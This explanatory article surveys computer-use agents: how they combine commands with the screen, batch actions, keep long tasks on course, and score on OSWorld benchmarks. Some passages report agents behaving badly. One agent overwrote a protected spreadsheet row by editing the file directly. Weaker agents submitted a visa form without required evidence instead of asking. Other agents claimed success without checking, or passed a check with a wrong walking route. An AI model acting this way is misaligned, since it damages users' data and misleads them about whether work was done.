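Commands can bypass help built into the interface. The bill form may fill in today's date, assign the next internal number and warn about a duplicate. A script that writes straight to the program's database may skip all three. The API may also do these things, but only if its developers included them.

Some programs can be operated only through the screen, and some tasks are naturally done there. For example, an agent has to see a page to move a logo until the layout looks balanced. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) advised models to use commands for precise or repetitive operations and the screen for those that depend on layout. On 320 tasks where Kimi K2.5 already had both methods, this advice raised its share of good attempts from 44 to 51 percent and lowered the average cost from 31 to 26 cents. A model that has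 both methods therefore also has to choose well between them.

### Several actions in one reply

Each call to the model takes time and costs money, and many actions don't need a fresh look at the screen. After clicking the "Supplier" field, the agent can type the name, press Tab and type the invoice number without taking a screenshot between steps. Current harnesses let the model return such a sequence, called a batch, in one reply. Aggarwal and Welleck allowed up to 16 inputs per batch, with a screenshot after each batch.

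The model plans a batch of actions assuming each one will work. Anthropic therefore tells developers to run the actions in order and stop at the first error. The harness then reports which actions succeeded, which one failed and which it skipped, and the model plans again. Many failures produce no error, though. A click on an empty part of the window is still valid, so the batch continues, and the text typed next goes nowhere or into the wrong field.

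A good place to end a batch of actions is just before something the model can't predict. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that fills in a form with 21 actions in one reply and stops at the next dialog whose contents are uncertain. About 40 percent of the agent's actions came in batches. Commands made up 41 percent of its actions on one set of desktop tasks and 55 percent on a newer set.

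Batching several actions in one reply also affects human approval. If the harness asks the user to confirm once per reply, the agent could fill in a bill and save it before the user sees either step. Anthropic advises checking before each action instead.

OpenAI takes batching further with GPT-6 Astra by recommending that developers let the model write code to operate the interface. One call can then contain loops and conditions as well as clicks. Separate mouse and keyboard actions are still available.

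### Screen and commands on the same tasks

Ordinary test results make it hard to tell which way of acting works better, because the tests usually also differ in their tasks and models. Several groups have addressed this by giving agents the same tasks and checking the final files and settings in the same way.

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared using the screen with using commands on 343 tasks that an agent could do either way. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 440 tasks in 18 programs and limited the command-line agents to a prepared set of commands for each program. Shi and colleagues gave models 244 desktop tasks twice, once with only the screen and once with the screen and commands.

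| Comparison | Model | Tasks completed through the screen | Tasks completed with commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenComputer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0%, in 622 seconds on average | 67.2%, in 141 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 59.1%, in 456 seconds | 24.3%, in 254 seconds |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2%, in 188 seconds |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0%, with the screen also available |
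| Yang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 26.9%, with the screen available through a helper |

Commands were much faster in the first two comparisons, but the agents completed fewer tasks with them. Zhou and colleagues traced most of this deficit to missing commands. The prepared commands could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the tasks' individual checks. Adding the missing commands raised the success rate from 48.2 to 69.3 percent, above the best screen-based result. The researchers had used the answer checks to decide what to add, so 69.3 percent is an upper bound, and users should expect less from off-the-shelf commands. Still, the size of the change suggests that a weak result with commands often reflects the available commands rather than the model.

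Gaps or faults in the commands caused 94 percent of the 80 failed command-line attempts that Zhou and colleagues examined. Of 80 failed attempts through the screen, 61 percent involved errors in the sequence of steps, such as a missing confirmation. In the rest, the agent failed to find the right menu or control.

In Shi and colleagues' test, letting strong models use commands as well as the screen made little difference. GPT-5.5 solved only three more of the 244 tasks. On tasks it solved both with and without commands, it took fewer steps with them, but its average over all tasks rose from 14.7 steps to 19.0. A much smaller model solved 41 more tasks after the researchers trained it on examples that combined commands with use of the screen.

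The newest comparison, by Aggarwal and Welleck in November 2026, made exactly the same operations available through buttons and commands. Scores then differed by no more than four points, and using the screen scored higher in two of four tests. The tasks were unusual, such as finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video, in software built for the purpose. The result fits Zhou and colleagues' finding about missing commands, but it is weak evidence of how buttons and commands would compare in an old accounting program.

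### StateAct

StateAct, which Yang and colleagues at Salesforce published in July 2026, is a harness that makes commands the default. Its main agent has a terminal, Python and a file editor, but no mouse or live view of the screen. It first looks for where a program stores its data. For tasks that depend on the screen, such as dismissing a dialog that no command can reach, it calls a second agent that works with screenshots and clicks. A third agent handles websites through their underlying structure.

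The researchers tested StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. It fully completed 26.9 percent of them, compared with 20.6 percent for the same model working from screenshots. The partial score, which is the average share of each task's checks that passed, rose from 54.8 to 61.6 percent. StateAct made more calls to the model (155 per task against 103), but most of them involved text rather than images, so the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80.

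The main agent called the screen-based helper on only 28 of the 108 tasks, but the helper still mattered. An agent with only a terminal had a partial score of 45.9 percent, well below the one that used screenshots. The terminal-only agent also lacked StateAct's other helpers and checks, so the missing screen accounts for an unknown part of the drop. When the researchers blocked the helper and gave the main agent direct control of the screen, the partial score fell to 51.3 percent, the largest drop from any single change they tried.

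Unlike the screenshot-based agent, StateAct divides work among agents and has a separate checker that inspects the saved result before the run can end. It also manages its records differently. The 6.3-point gain therefore comes from the whole design, not just the use of commands. On a benchmark of shorter tasks, the two systems scored almost the same, at 78.4 and 77.3 percent.

Many errors also remained despite better access to the data. Of the 79 tasks that StateAct did not fully complete, the researchers attributed 38 to faulty reasoning, such as a misread instruction or a wrong value. The checker could catch a missing or unsaved file, but it let through 68 of the 76 incomplete tasks that reached it, mostly because it misinterpreted the source material in the same way as the main agent. In the invoice example, it would notice that a bill was never saved, but it would approve a bill with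 the wrong amount if both agents mistook the pre-tax amount for the total.

### When the screen changes before the click

The screenshot an agent acts on can be out of date by the time it clicks, because the model may take several seconds to reply and the screen can change in the meantime. Suppose the screenshot shows "Save" at (1224, 680), and while the model is working, the duplicate-invoice warning appears with its "Yes" button at the same point. The harness clicks the coordinates from the model's reply, and the agent accepts a warning that wasn't in its screenshot. An RPA robot that looks for a button named "Save" at the moment of clicking would not make this mistake.

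Batches lengthen the gap between screenshot and action, because the last action in a batch depends on a screenshot taken before the first. Waiting for human approval can add minutes. OpenAI's sample code checks that the click point lies inside the permitted control when it approves the click, and again immediately before clicking in case the page has changed. If the control has moved, the code raises an error instead of clicking. These checks require a way to locate the control without relying on the screenshot, and a program with a poor accessibility tree may not offer one.

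A screenshot taken too early causes a different fault. The agent clicks "Save", and the harness captures the screen before the accounting program responds. The form looks unchanged, as if the click had missed, so the agent clicks "Save" again, which may create a second bill. Models also make the reverse mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without checking the result.

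The simplest remedy is to wait. One of Anthropic's code samples pauses for half a second after each click, which would be far too short on the day the accounting program takes 40 seconds to save. A longer pause would slow down every other click. Unlike the robot, the agent can recognise a progress bar, wait and look again without a rule for slow days.

When an agent uses both clicks and commands, what it sees on the screen can be out of date for another reason. If it uses a command to change a spreadsheet file that is already open, the window may still show the old figures, and saving from that window may overwrite the change. Shi and colleagues had to add software that refreshes each program's window after a command edits its file.

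## How an agent keeps a long task on course

In a task of several hundred actions, an agent can make every click correctly and still fail because it forgot a rule it read near the start or missed an email that changed the job. The model and the harness both help prevent these failures.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

XLANG's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses an expense claim as an example. The user has attended a conference in San Diego and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim the registration fee, flights and lodging. A guideline for claims is already open in a word processor. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in an online bank account, and the user's personal details are in an earlier claim. The agent has to use all of these to complete the claim in a reimbursement portal.

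In one recorded run, the agent started with the guideline and had reached the account codes for each type of expense by step 9. It then opened the receipts, including one for four nights in Menlo Park that listed $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 for service and $247.38 in tax before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent could easily have copied the wrong figure. At step 139 it opened the earlier claim to find the user's employee number, which appeared nowhere else. It compared the receipts with the bank's records at step 249 and wrote a script that assembled three attachments at step 274. By step 290 it was filling in the new form, using account codes it had read 281 steps before, and it submitted the claim at step 492. The run earned a partial score of 0.76, with small mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments.

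The task also includes an email that arrives midway and changes the claim, and an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. The published steps of this run include neither, so the table uses made-up details for both.

| Stage | What the agent finds | What it must still know afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Account codes and rules for attachments | 10120 for airfare, 10148 for the subsistence allowance, and which documents to attach |
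| Receipts | San Diego, three nights, $1,230.62; Menlo Park, four nights, $2,353.99; flights and registration | Each total, its dates and the email that proves it |
| Earlier claim | Employee number 00116802, cost centre 14700 | Both numbers, and that the old claim's amounts do not belong in the new one |
| Bank account | Two charges for flights and two for lodging | Which charge matches which receipt |
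| New email (made up) | Stanford will pay for Menlo Park directly | Which form lines, totals and attachments included Menlo Park and now need changing |
| Inconsistency (made up) | The bank charged more for a flight than the receipt shows, and no document explains why | The open question, and that the claim must wait for an answer |
| Submission | An almost complete form | All of the above, plus which lines are finished |

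### Dividing the goal and revising the plan

A model can divide the claim into parts by writing a plan before it acts: read the guideline, collect the receipts, check them against the bank, fill in the form. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to restate the user's goal before its first action and to write out its reasoning before every action. The plan is ordinary text in the record, so the model can change it at any step.

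Some harnesses use a separate planner instead. One call to a model produces a list of subgoals, and a second model, the worker, carries them out. This keeps each piece of work small, but the subgoals can go out of date. If the subgoals include entering both hotel stays, the worker may still enter the Menlo Park stay after Stanford's email.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent running GPT-5 with and without a separate planner on OSWorld, an older benchmark of short desktop tasks. Removing the planner raised the success rate from 48.8 to 57.9 percent and halved the average time per task. The paper concludes that current models can keep track of a short plan without a separate planner. However, OSWorld tasks take about 30 steps on average, so the result may not hold for a claim that takes 493 steps.

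When an agent revises its plan, it also has to revise finished work. In a purchase-order task from the same benchmark as the expense claim, a manager sends messages while the agent is filling in the form. In one message, the manager raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the message still has to find every line it completed under the old rules, which is hard if it kept its decisions but not the reasons for them.

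The model and the harness contribute to each part of this work in different ways:

| Job | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Writes the plan and changes it | Can store the plan and show it to the model again |
| Recording | Chooses which facts to write down | Saves the actions and screenshots, and selects what the model sees again |
| Checking | Compares the result with the request | Can run a separate check and refuse to end the run |
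| Stopping | Sends a reply with no action in it | Enforces limits on steps and cost |
| Asking | Notices that something is missing or contradictory | Delivers the question and waits for the answer |

Models lose track of their goals in long runs, so the harness has to help. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) cites evidence that models drift from the original objective and pay less attention to the middle of a long input. The agent product Manus counters both tendencies by repeating the objective at the end of the input, but someone still has to update the repeated text when the goal changes.

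### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The probability of completing n steps without an error is then p^n. With 99 percent reliability:

0.99^30 ≈ 0.74
0.99^318 ≈ 0.04

The same agent would finish about three-quarters of 30-step tasks but only 4 percent of tasks with 318 steps, the average number of actions Claude Opus 4.7 took per task on OSWorld 2.0. To finish half of the 318-step tasks, the agent would have to get 99.8 percent of its steps right.

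Detection and repair break this model, because a failed step no longer has to mean a failed task. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors in time, the probability becomes

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))^n

If the agent caught half of its errors (r = 0.5), it would finish 20 percent of the 318-step tasks. If it caught 90 percent (r = 0.9), it would finish 73 percent, the same improvement as making one-tenth as many errors. The agents tested on OSWorld 2.0 devoted less than 7 percent of their activity to recovery and repair.

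The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. An agent that misreads the account code for airfare will get every flight line wrong, even if it types each one perfectly. Other errors, such as a click on an empty part of the window, do no damage. A repair can cause a new error, as when an agent presses "Save" again and creates a second bill. So although the formula explains why long tasks are difficult, it cannot predict how often a particular agent will finish them.

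### What the agent can remember

Every call to the model includes the record so far, and the harness controls how much of it to keep. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per screenshot, resending every screenshot over a 30-step run uses 697,500 tokens. Keeping only the last three means sending 1 + 2 + 3 × 28 = 87 images, or 130,500 tokens. Over 318 steps, the totals are about 76 million and 1.4 million tokens.

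Most harnesses limit the number of screenshots they keep. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept three and found this a good balance between performance and efficiency. Xue and colleagues kept five. Both groups also kept a text record of earlier actions.

A larger context window, which lets a model take in more material at once, would not solve the whole problem. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) points out that it doesn't ensure the model uses that material well. Old screenshots can also distract the model. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that replaying them takes a lot of computation and adds noise, and cites an agent that needed about 30 percent less computation after its developers compressed its history.

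Once a screenshot is gone, the model has only what it or the harness wrote down. In the expense claim, an agent that keeps three screenshots can no longer see the account codes a few steps after it leaves the guideline. The simplest remedy is to keep the list of actions and replace each old observation with a placeholder. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* cites a 2025 study in which this roughly halved costs for coding agents and worked as well as summaries. However, a desktop agent may not be able to reopen a closed dialog the way a coding agent can usually reopen a file.

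Summarizing earlier steps keeps more of their meaning in less space. The ByteDance system in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) keeps recent steps in full and compresses earlier ones into descriptions of what the agent intended and what happened. A summary can omit details the agent needs later, because it is written before it's clear which ones will matter. For example, "Checked both lodging receipts" is accurate but omits the amounts, the dates and the emails to attach.

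Some harnesses make summaries reversible. *ACM* (2026) describes a research agent whose harness saves the original messages to disk and numbers each summary so that the model can look up the details. This works only if the model detects that something is missing. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a harness that, as a last resort, deletes low-value history according to fixed rules when the record comes close to the model's limit. The run can then continue, but nobody has checked whether the task still needs any of the deleted history.

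The model uses notes to record chosen facts exactly, such as "airfare = 10120". These notes, including any errors in them, can last for hundreds of steps. If the agent writes 10210 instead, it will later treat that number as a fact. A correct note can also become misleading, as the one about Menlo Park does after Stanford's email. A note copied from a hostile message can carry an attacker's instructions into later steps.

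The harness in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) shows the model a combination of recent screenshots, compressed history and structured notes. It stores a complete record of the run separately, so a person can later check what the agent saw at step 9, even if the model could no longer see it at step 290.

Caching reduces the cost of resending the record without removing any information. The provider stores its processed version of the beginning of the record and charges less when the harness sends the same material again. The saving applies only up to the first change in the record. If a harness drops the oldest screenshot at every step, the record changes near the beginning each time, and the model has to process almost everything after that point again. If the harness instead drops ten screenshots every ten steps, the beginning stays the same between drops. The record is longer on average,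 but the harness can reuse more of it.

### Checking the result and deciding to stop

A careful agent would reopen the submitted claim, compare each line with its receipt and count the attachments. Xue and colleagues trained their model to take such extra steps, such as checking a file's status, and to cite what is on the screen before it reports a task as finished.

Stopping at the right moment is a separate skill from operating a program. Wang and colleagues tested a model on recorded tasks with known acceptable actions for each step. It got 82 percent of mouse actions right but only 56 percent of decisions to stop. In live tests, raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps increased their largest model's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, to 45.0 percent. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 50 steps, but the researchers also saw models waste the extra steps on loops and unnoticed errors.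 These results date from 2025, and newer models do better on the same benchmark.

A harness can have a separate program or model check the agent's work. The checker in *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the machine after an agent has finished. In one case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other automated judges accepted the run, but the checker rejected it after reading the media program's stored files. In another, the judges approved an exported file, but the checker found its text at the top of the picture instead of in the centre.

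A second check helps less when it relies on the same wrong information. A checker that compares the expense form with the agent's notes will find a missing airfare code, but it won't notice if the agent copied the code incorrectly from the guideline into its notes. To catch that error, the checker has to read the guideline itself.

### When to ask the user

An agent can't solve some problems with only the information on the computer. If the charge on the bank statement doesn't match the receipt and nothing there explains the difference, more searching won't help, and choosing either figure would be a guess.

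*OSWORLD 2.0* describes an agent that handled such a problem well. It was filling in a US visa application for a student and found a bank certificate for $12,000, although the programme cost $18,000. It had completed all nine questionnaires, but it stopped before the signature and asked for an updated certificate. When the user supplied one, the agent noticed that the new file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so it asked again.

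*AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when users' instructions left out constraints. The paper recommends that users state in advance which data the agent may read, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. For the expense claim, a user could write, "Do not submit anything if a receipt and a bank charge disagree."

Each question an agent asks interrupts the user, so asking more is not always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined incomplete software tasks with simulated users and found that results often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask relevant questions that the user could answer performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The model asked all its questions before starting work, so the experiment did not test the harder decision of whether to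 interrupt a task halfway through.

Developers can also train an agent to recognise when it should consult the user. *Fara-1.5* (2026) calls these moments critical points. A model checks each example run, and the developers discard any run in which the agent passed a critical point without approval. This training makes the agent more likely to ask, whereas a harness can guarantee that the user is asked before an action it recognises, such as pressing "Submit". However, an ordinary approval rule cannot detect that a receipt and a bank charge do not match.

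### Learning from recorded people

The most direct way to teach these skills is imitation, in which developers show a model what was on a person's screen and train it to predict what the person did next. Wang and colleagues did this with XLANG's recordings of people working on their own computers. A model trained on the screens and actions alone from about 27,000 recorded tasks, some of them unpublished, completed only 4.4 percent of OSWorld's tasks.

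The recordings did not include the reasons for each action, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write them. It compared the screens before and after each action, explained what had changed and marked steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The model in training did not learn to imitate the marked steps, but it learned from the later reasoning that identified and corrected them. The researchers therefore kept recordings in which people had made mistakes.

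Their largest model reached 45.0 percent in 2025. It was much bigger than the model that scored 4.4 percent and was trained on more data, including runs by other AI agents, so the written reasoning accounts for only part of the gain.

A model trained by imitation can compound its mistakes, which matters most in long tasks. One mistake may put it in a situation that no one in the recordings faced, and its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) notes that models trained this way often struggle to recover, explore or verify their work.

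### Learning from practice

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise whole tasks on simulated desktops and learn from the rewards. ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 with several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. After each round, ByteDance used the best runs as examples for the next round of fine-tuning and sent weaker ones to an earlier, broader training stage. A better model produced better examples, which helped improve the next version. UI-TARS-2 scored 47.5 percent on OSWorld in September 2025.

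To learn from practice, an agent needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Xue and colleagues had a model write each task together with a program that checks the final state of the machine. The program gives a reward of 1 if the state meets every condition and 0 otherwise. If the task is to sort a spreadsheet, for example, the checker would open the saved file. They ran the checkers to find faults, had another agent attempt the tasks, and inspected cases where the checker and a separate model disagreed. They produced tens of thousands of tasks this way.

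Xue and colleagues began with about 1,000 good example runs and then trained the model on its own successful runs. When a run failed, they compared it with a successful one and looked for the first step where the two runs took different actions in the same situation. They used that step to create two lessons. The first taught the model to prefer the correct action. The second began just after the mistake and taught the model to stop, describe the unexpected screen and plan a repair.

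Both lessons pair a preferred response w with a rejected response l. Training reduces the quantity

−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the model becomes more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one.

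The resulting model completed 56.7 percent of OSWorld in January 2026, about 15 points more than the model it started from. But its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding small controls, fell from 57.1 to 49.8 percent. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to general training data that did not suit the original model.

A single reward at the end gives little information about a long run. An agent that completes nine-tenths of an expense claim gets the same 0 as one that never opens the guideline. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training with scores between 0 and 1, so that partly correct results can earn credit. In *PRO-CUA* (2026), another model grades candidate actions at each step, which lets the agent learn from both successful and failed runs. However, the agent will also learn the grader's mistakes.

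Training material has become easier to obtain. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) releases a platform with more than 30,000 tasks that software can check. The platform uses the same harness to train and test a model, so the model can practise with the observations and actions it will have during testing.

### Choosing among several attempts

An agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. Wang and colleagues found that a difference as small as the date on the computer could change the outcome. For example, one run reopened a closed browser tab with a keyboard shortcut, while another searched the history menu and had more chances to go wrong.

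Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used this variation without training the model further. Their Agent S3 attempts the same task up to ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the computer. A model looks at the screens before and after each action and writes a short account of what changed. Another model compares the accounts and picks one attempt.

With GPT-5, a single attempt succeeded 62.6 percent of the time, and choosing from ten attempts raised this to 69.9 percent. Choosing from five attempts each by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 raised it to 72.6 percent, about the same as the 72.4 percent recorded for people. One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20, plus the cost of describing and comparing them.

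The method depends on the judge. On 159 tasks with both good and bad attempts, it chose a good one 78 percent of the time according to the benchmark's checks. The researchers reviewed the apparent errors by hand, found that the checks had rejected some valid solutions, and raised the figure to 93 percent. One of the real errors occurred because the model overlooked a minus sign.

| System | Approach | OSWorld score | Date of result |
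|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Imitation with added reasoning | 45.0% | 2025 |
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | Reinforcement learning on virtual machines | 47.5% | September 2025 |
| Xue and colleagues | Practice on generated tasks, with lessons from failures | 56.7% | January 2026 |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | Choice among ten attempts by two models | 72.6% | February 2026 |

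The systems used different models, step limits and versions of the benchmark, so the table cannot show which approach works best. The scores are also old. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent on the corrected version of OSWorld.

Repeated attempts suit tasks whose effects stay inside a copy of the computer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that attempts can interfere with one another through shared services such as email, cloud storage and shopping carts. Ten attempts at the expense claim would need ten copies of the inbox and the reimbursement portal. With only one portal, the user's employer could receive ten claims for the same trip.

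## How much computer work agents now complete

Agents now complete most of the short desktop tasks that researchers set them. On work that takes a person an hour or two, they get many of the details right but usually leave something wrong or missing. The size of this gap depends on the benchmark, how many steps it allows and what it counts as done.

### How a benchmark tests an agent

A computer-use benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a machine in a known starting state and a program that checks the result. To turn the invoice job into such a task, a researcher could prepare a virtual machine with the accounting program installed and three emails in the "Invoices" folder. Two contain the same bill from Acme for 5,400, and the third contains a bill from Birch Ltd for 800. The benchmark starts a fresh copy of this machine, gives the agent the user's goal, and lets it work until it stops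 or reaches the step limit. The checker then reads the accounting program's database.

| Check | Weight | One agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's bill exists, with a total of 5,400 | 0.3 | Pass |
| Acme's bill is a draft | 0.2 | Fail |
| Birch's bill exists, with a total of 800 | 0.3 | Pass |
| No bill appears twice | 0.1 | Pass |
| No payment has gone out | 0.1 | Pass |

This agent saved Acme's bill outright, although the user wanted anything above 5,000 left as a draft. It earns a partial score of 0.8, but under binary completion the task counts as a failure. For a benchmark with N tasks, the two measures are

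binary completion = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ
partial score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is 1 if task i passes check j and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that check. The weights within a task add up to 1.

A partial score is hard to interpret without knowing the checks. An agent that did nothing would earn 0.2 in this example, because it would create no duplicates and pay nobody. The checker also tests only the final state, not how the agent reached it. This is fair to an agent that finds an unexpected method, but the checks have to cover everything the user cares about. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker tests only the points along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

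### From 12 to 86 percent on short tasks

OSWorld, the benchmark most developers of desktop agents have reported results on, came out in 2024. Its tasks use ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP, and each is scored pass or fail. A person typically takes about two minutes to do one. The best agent at the time completed about 12 percent of the tasks, while people completed 72.4 percent.

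OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, with results from July 2025 onwards. Yutori, a company that makes its own agents, keeps a copy of the official results. Its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows how quickly the scores rose. The agents in this table did not use an accessibility tree or run code.

| Date of result | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The OpenAI model behind Operator | 50 | 31.3% |
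| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a small specialised model | 100 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

Any two rows can differ partly because the test conditions differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9 percent of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100. The harness also affects the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.1 to 81.5 percent in a harness from the company Pointer, which also let it run code. Another agent that can run code, from the company Intelligence Indeed, has the highest score on the list, 90.2 percent. The RPA vendor UiPath has also entered an agent, which reached 67.1 percent with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Most entries come from a single run, so a gap of a point or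 two may be due to chance.

People scored 72.4 percent on the original tasks, before the corrections, so their score isn't exactly comparable with the newer ones. But the corrections are unlikely to explain a lead of almost 14 points. On tasks of this length, the best agents now do at least as well as the people who took the test.

XLANG, which maintains OSWorld, argues that high scores on the benchmark hide how rarely an agent completes a whole piece of work. The benchmark's tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications, and each asks for a self-contained change.

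### OSWorld 2.0 and work that takes hours

XLANG published OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as those in the first version. They range from filing an insurance claim to rebuilding a part in engineering software from a drawing. The test machine comes with 31 websites, including an inbox, a bank and a team chat. XLANG hosts these sites itself so that researchers can reset them between runs and inspect them afterwards.

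Some tasks, like the expense claim, need information that isn't on the computer. The agent can ask for it from a simulated user, which is a language model given a few facts about the task. The checker applies an average of 27.25 checks to the final state. Most are ordinary code, but a language model judges questions such as whether an email suits its context, and those judgements make up 11.5 percent of the total score. Two people independently worked through every task to confirm it could be done.

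XLANG tested seven models, all working from screenshots with a limit of 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, fully completing 20.6 percent of the tasks when it could batch its actions. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0 percent, and MiniMax M3 and Kimi 2.6 completed 4.6 percent each.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8 percent in the same run. A completed task contributes its full weight to that average, which makes it possible to work out how far the agent got on the rest:

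(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43

The tasks Claude Opus 4.8 left unfinished were, on average, less than half right. Some were nearly complete, but many were not. The same calculation for GPT-5.5, whose partial score was 49.5 percent, gives an average of 0.42 on unfinished tasks. The two models got about equally far on the tasks they failed, and Claude Opus 4.8 was ahead mainly because it finished more tasks.

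Completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20 and 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10 percent of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models XLANG plotted completed none of the longer ones. Even among tasks a person can do in under half an hour, XLANG classed only 11 percent as easy for agents and 44 percent as hard. Agents faced obstacles other than length, such as a pop-up advertisement that drifts across a hotel booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent clicks where the close button was in its last screenshot.

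Raising the step limit helps some models more than others. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3 percent with a limit of 150 steps, 39.8 percent with 300 and 49.1 percent with 500. GPT-5.5 already scored 46.7 percent with 150 steps and gained nothing between 300 and 500. Its score was therefore more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but the two were level at 500.

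Attempts were also expensive. An attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or about $350 per completed task when failed attempts are included. For GPT-5.5, the costs were about $26 and $196. Neither model's figures include the time a person would need to check which results were complete.

### What the agents got wrong

XLANG read the recorded runs and concluded that agents could nearly always click, type and write code well enough but struggled to keep track of the whole task.

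The agents lost track of constraints they had already read, such as a required file format or file-naming rule, and similarly got details of the expense claim wrong by the time they submitted it. They also missed updates. In the purchase-order task, where a manager keeps changing the rules by chat message, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order but overlooked a colleague's approval of a purchase. GPT-5.5 failed the same task by editing the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwriting a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

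That difference between the models appeared across the benchmark. GPT-5.5 put 78 percent of its effort into code and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort equally between those operations and the screen. XLANG recorded one run per model for this analysis, so it describes how these models worked but can't show which style is better.

Some agents guessed when they should have asked. On the student visa application, one agent stopped to request an updated bank certificate, but weaker ones submitted the form without the financial evidence. Many also failed to check their work. In the engineering task, agents produced a bracket that looked right but did not check its dimensions against the drawing. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and carried on with its plan anyway.

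The evidence is stronger for some of these failures than for others. Of the 108 tasks, 43 depend on information that nobody states outright, which is enough to see a pattern. Only ten involve messages that arrive midway, and only six require the agent to ask the user something, so a model's score on those six could change a good deal if different tasks were used.

The benchmark also may not represent professional work well. About 90 percent of the tasks came from a small team of trained annotators, who learned the software from tutorials and documentation. XLANG also interviewed practitioners but found this too expensive to do on a large scale. Research, education and creative production account for over 40 percent of the tasks, so the overall figure may not hold for other work, such as bookkeeping. XLANG reports safety separately from the score, so an agent may have caused harm during a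 task that counts as completed.

### Results since June 2026

Newer models score considerably higher on both measures. Their scores may not be directly comparable, because the benchmark now has two versions of its tasks (June and August 2026), a subset that runs without internet access, and several harnesses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks completed in full. Steel.dev, which collects published results, ranks models by partial score, so models can appear to fail most of the benchmark on one site and pass most of it on the other.

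These are the results for tasks completed in full:

| Model | Fully completed | Run by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | XLANG | June version, batched actions, 500 steps |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | Snorkel AI | 500 steps |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | Simular | Simular's own agent, at $15.70 per task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | Highest effort setting, batched actions, 500 steps |
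| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | Meta | August version, Meta's own harness, 500 steps |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | Anthropic | August version with modified tasks and grading, 500 steps |

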